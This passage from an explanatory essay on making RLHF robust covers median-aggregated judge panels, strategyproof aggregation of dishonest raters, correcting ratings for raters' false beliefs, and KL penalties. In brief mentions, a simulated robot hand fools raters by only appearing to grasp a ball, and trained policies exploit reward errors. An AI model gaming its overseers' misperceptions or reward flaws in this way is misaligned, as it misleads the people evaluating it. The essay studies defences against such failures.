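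The researchers replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from the judges' scores. For a single score, this is the ordinary median. When judges score several qualities at once, it can also discount unusual combinations, such as a 0 for accuracy and a 5 for clarity when everyone else gives about 2.5 for both.

Their guarantee builds on a geometric fact. If a share α of the judges is broken, α is less than half, and the rest are all within a distance r of the correct scores, then the geometric median is no further from the correct scores than

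r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

With three broken judges out of nine, this is 1.15r, and with four it is 1.67r. With five there is no limit.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges, drawn from 13 open models, by replacing some of their scores with bad ones. They combined the judges' scores using either the mean or the geometric median. When 30 per cent of one panel's scores were set to random extremes, its typical error against human ratings on a scale of 0 to 4 was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The mean sometimes did hundreds of times worse when bad scores could fall far outside the scale, though a developer could prevent most of that by rejecting such scores. The two methods differed little when the bad scores were all zeros or reversed the correct ones.

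This protection reduces accuracy only slightly. Without added corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4 per cent higher than the mean's, and usually about 1 per cent higher. But these tests measured only the accuracy of scores. No policy was trained on the scores, and training would lead a policy to exploit any remaining errors.

A median also can't remove an error that most judges share. If five of nine judges overrate a risky loan by two points and the other four score it correctly, the median is two points too high. The median would also have been wrong whenever all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong.

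When a panel represents people, taking the median can discard the score of a judge who is right. In the loan example, it discards the sister's objection to answer A, and A wins with a median of 7, against 6 for B and 5 for C.

### Raters who exaggerate

People who know that their ratings will shape an assistant may misreport what they want. Suppose the borrower cares only about his savings and his sister only about her safety. One answer provides ½ a unit of each, and another provides ¾ of a unit of savings and no safety. If both report honestly, the first answer has the higher total, 1 to ¾. If he pretends to dislike her safety as much as he likes his savings, his reported score for the first answer falls to 0, and the second wins, ¾ to ½. He gains ¼ of a unit of savings, and she loses ½ a unit of safety.

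This is a version of an example from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a single dishonest rater can make one existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. A method that never rewards a lie can also do badly. With k raters, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or a third for a family of three. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which any such method must either always follow one particular rater or only ever choose between two fixed options.

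Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for limiting what a liar can gain. Their method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each of d features of a reply, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. With n comparisons from each rater, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

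gain from misreporting ≤ κ √(d/n)

average welfare lost ≤ √(d/k) + κ* k √(d/n)

where κ and κ* are smaller when the comparisons cover the possible policies better. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the limit on a liar's gain. The limit on lost welfare becomes small only with many raters as well, so it promises little to a family of three.

These limits also depend on the strong assumption that the developer can choose any combination of the features within some range. That assumption fails in the example above, where more savings for the borrower means less safety for his sister, so the method isn't proved to work for the kind of conflict in which people have most reason to lie. The loss limit also assumes that the median of many raters' weights is close to their average, which may not be true if a few people have far more at stake than the rest. The main text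 reports no experiments.

### Raters who misread what the AI did

Honest raters can mislead a developer if they misunderstand what they are rating. In an early case, people rated video of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Some gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to be holding it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such a rating as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. The developer could then infer from a good rating that the person values grasping, and reward real grasps.

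They assume that a person's values attach to features of the AI's behaviour and add up:

true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × how much the person values it)

rating = sum of (believed amount of each feature × how much the person values it)

A developer who knows what a person believed can infer that person's values from their ratings, then use those values to evaluate what actually happened.

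Suppose a rater gives 3 points to a reply that saves a borrower money, without noticing that it also puts the borrower's sister at risk. This shows that the saving is worth 3, but leaves the value of the risk unknown. The rater then gives −2 to another reply with the same saving and the same risk, this time noticing the risk. The risk must be worth −5, so the developer can correct the first rating to −2 without asking the rater to look again.

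Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the actual features of every possible reply can be written as a sum of multiples of the features the rater believed were in the examples. The rater may misread some examples, but must notice each important feature in at least one. In one of their cases, a reviewer overlooks the security flaw in the only flawed program they are shown. The ratings then contain no information about how much the reviewer minds such flaws, and a reward that favors them would fit the data perfectly. Adding one program whose flaw the reviewer notices solves the problem. Knowing in advance how some of a person's values are related can also make up for a missing example.

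Nobody knows exactly what a rater believes. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows, and if the ratings still determine a single answer. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large language model, but have not tried it. Their main analysis also assumes that people can state the exact value of what they think they see. The method corrects for false beliefs about the AI's behaviour, but a borrower who understands the advice perfectly may still want something that is bad for him.

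### Staying close to the starting model

Developers can also limit the damage from errors they have not found by keeping the policy close to the starting model. The penalty in RLHF does this. With strength β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each reply a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model reassures the borrower 90 per cent of the time, suggests his sister's guarantee 9 per cent of the time and the small loan 1 per cent of the time, and these replies earn rewards of 1, 1 and 3 respectively. Training raises the share of small-loan replies to only 7 per cent with β at 1, but to 97 per cent with β at 0.25.

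Under the stronger penalty, 93 per cent of borrowers are not advised to take the small loan. This protects them if the high reward for that advice is a mistake. But the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so it withholds the advice from just as many borrowers when it is the best advice.

A standard inequality from information theory shows the same trade-off. If welfare runs from 0 to 10 and the average drift is D, measured as RLHF measures it, then average welfare can't change by more than 10 × √(D/2) in either direction. A drift of 0.02 limits the loss to one point, but it also limits the gain to one point. At a drift of 2, the limit is ten points, which rules out nothing. Even picking the best of ten replies can produce a drift of about 1.4, which allows a change of more than eight points. An average also hides rare disasters. Kwa and colleagues showed that a policy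 can barely drift and still write a few extreme replies.

In practice, the penalty has not prevented the main failures. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. Liang and colleagues include the penalty in the objective they describe, but training on immediate ratings still left their simulated shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The penalty also makes the starting model's faults harder to correct. If that model already suggests the sister's guarantee too often, the policy is penalized for suggesting it less.
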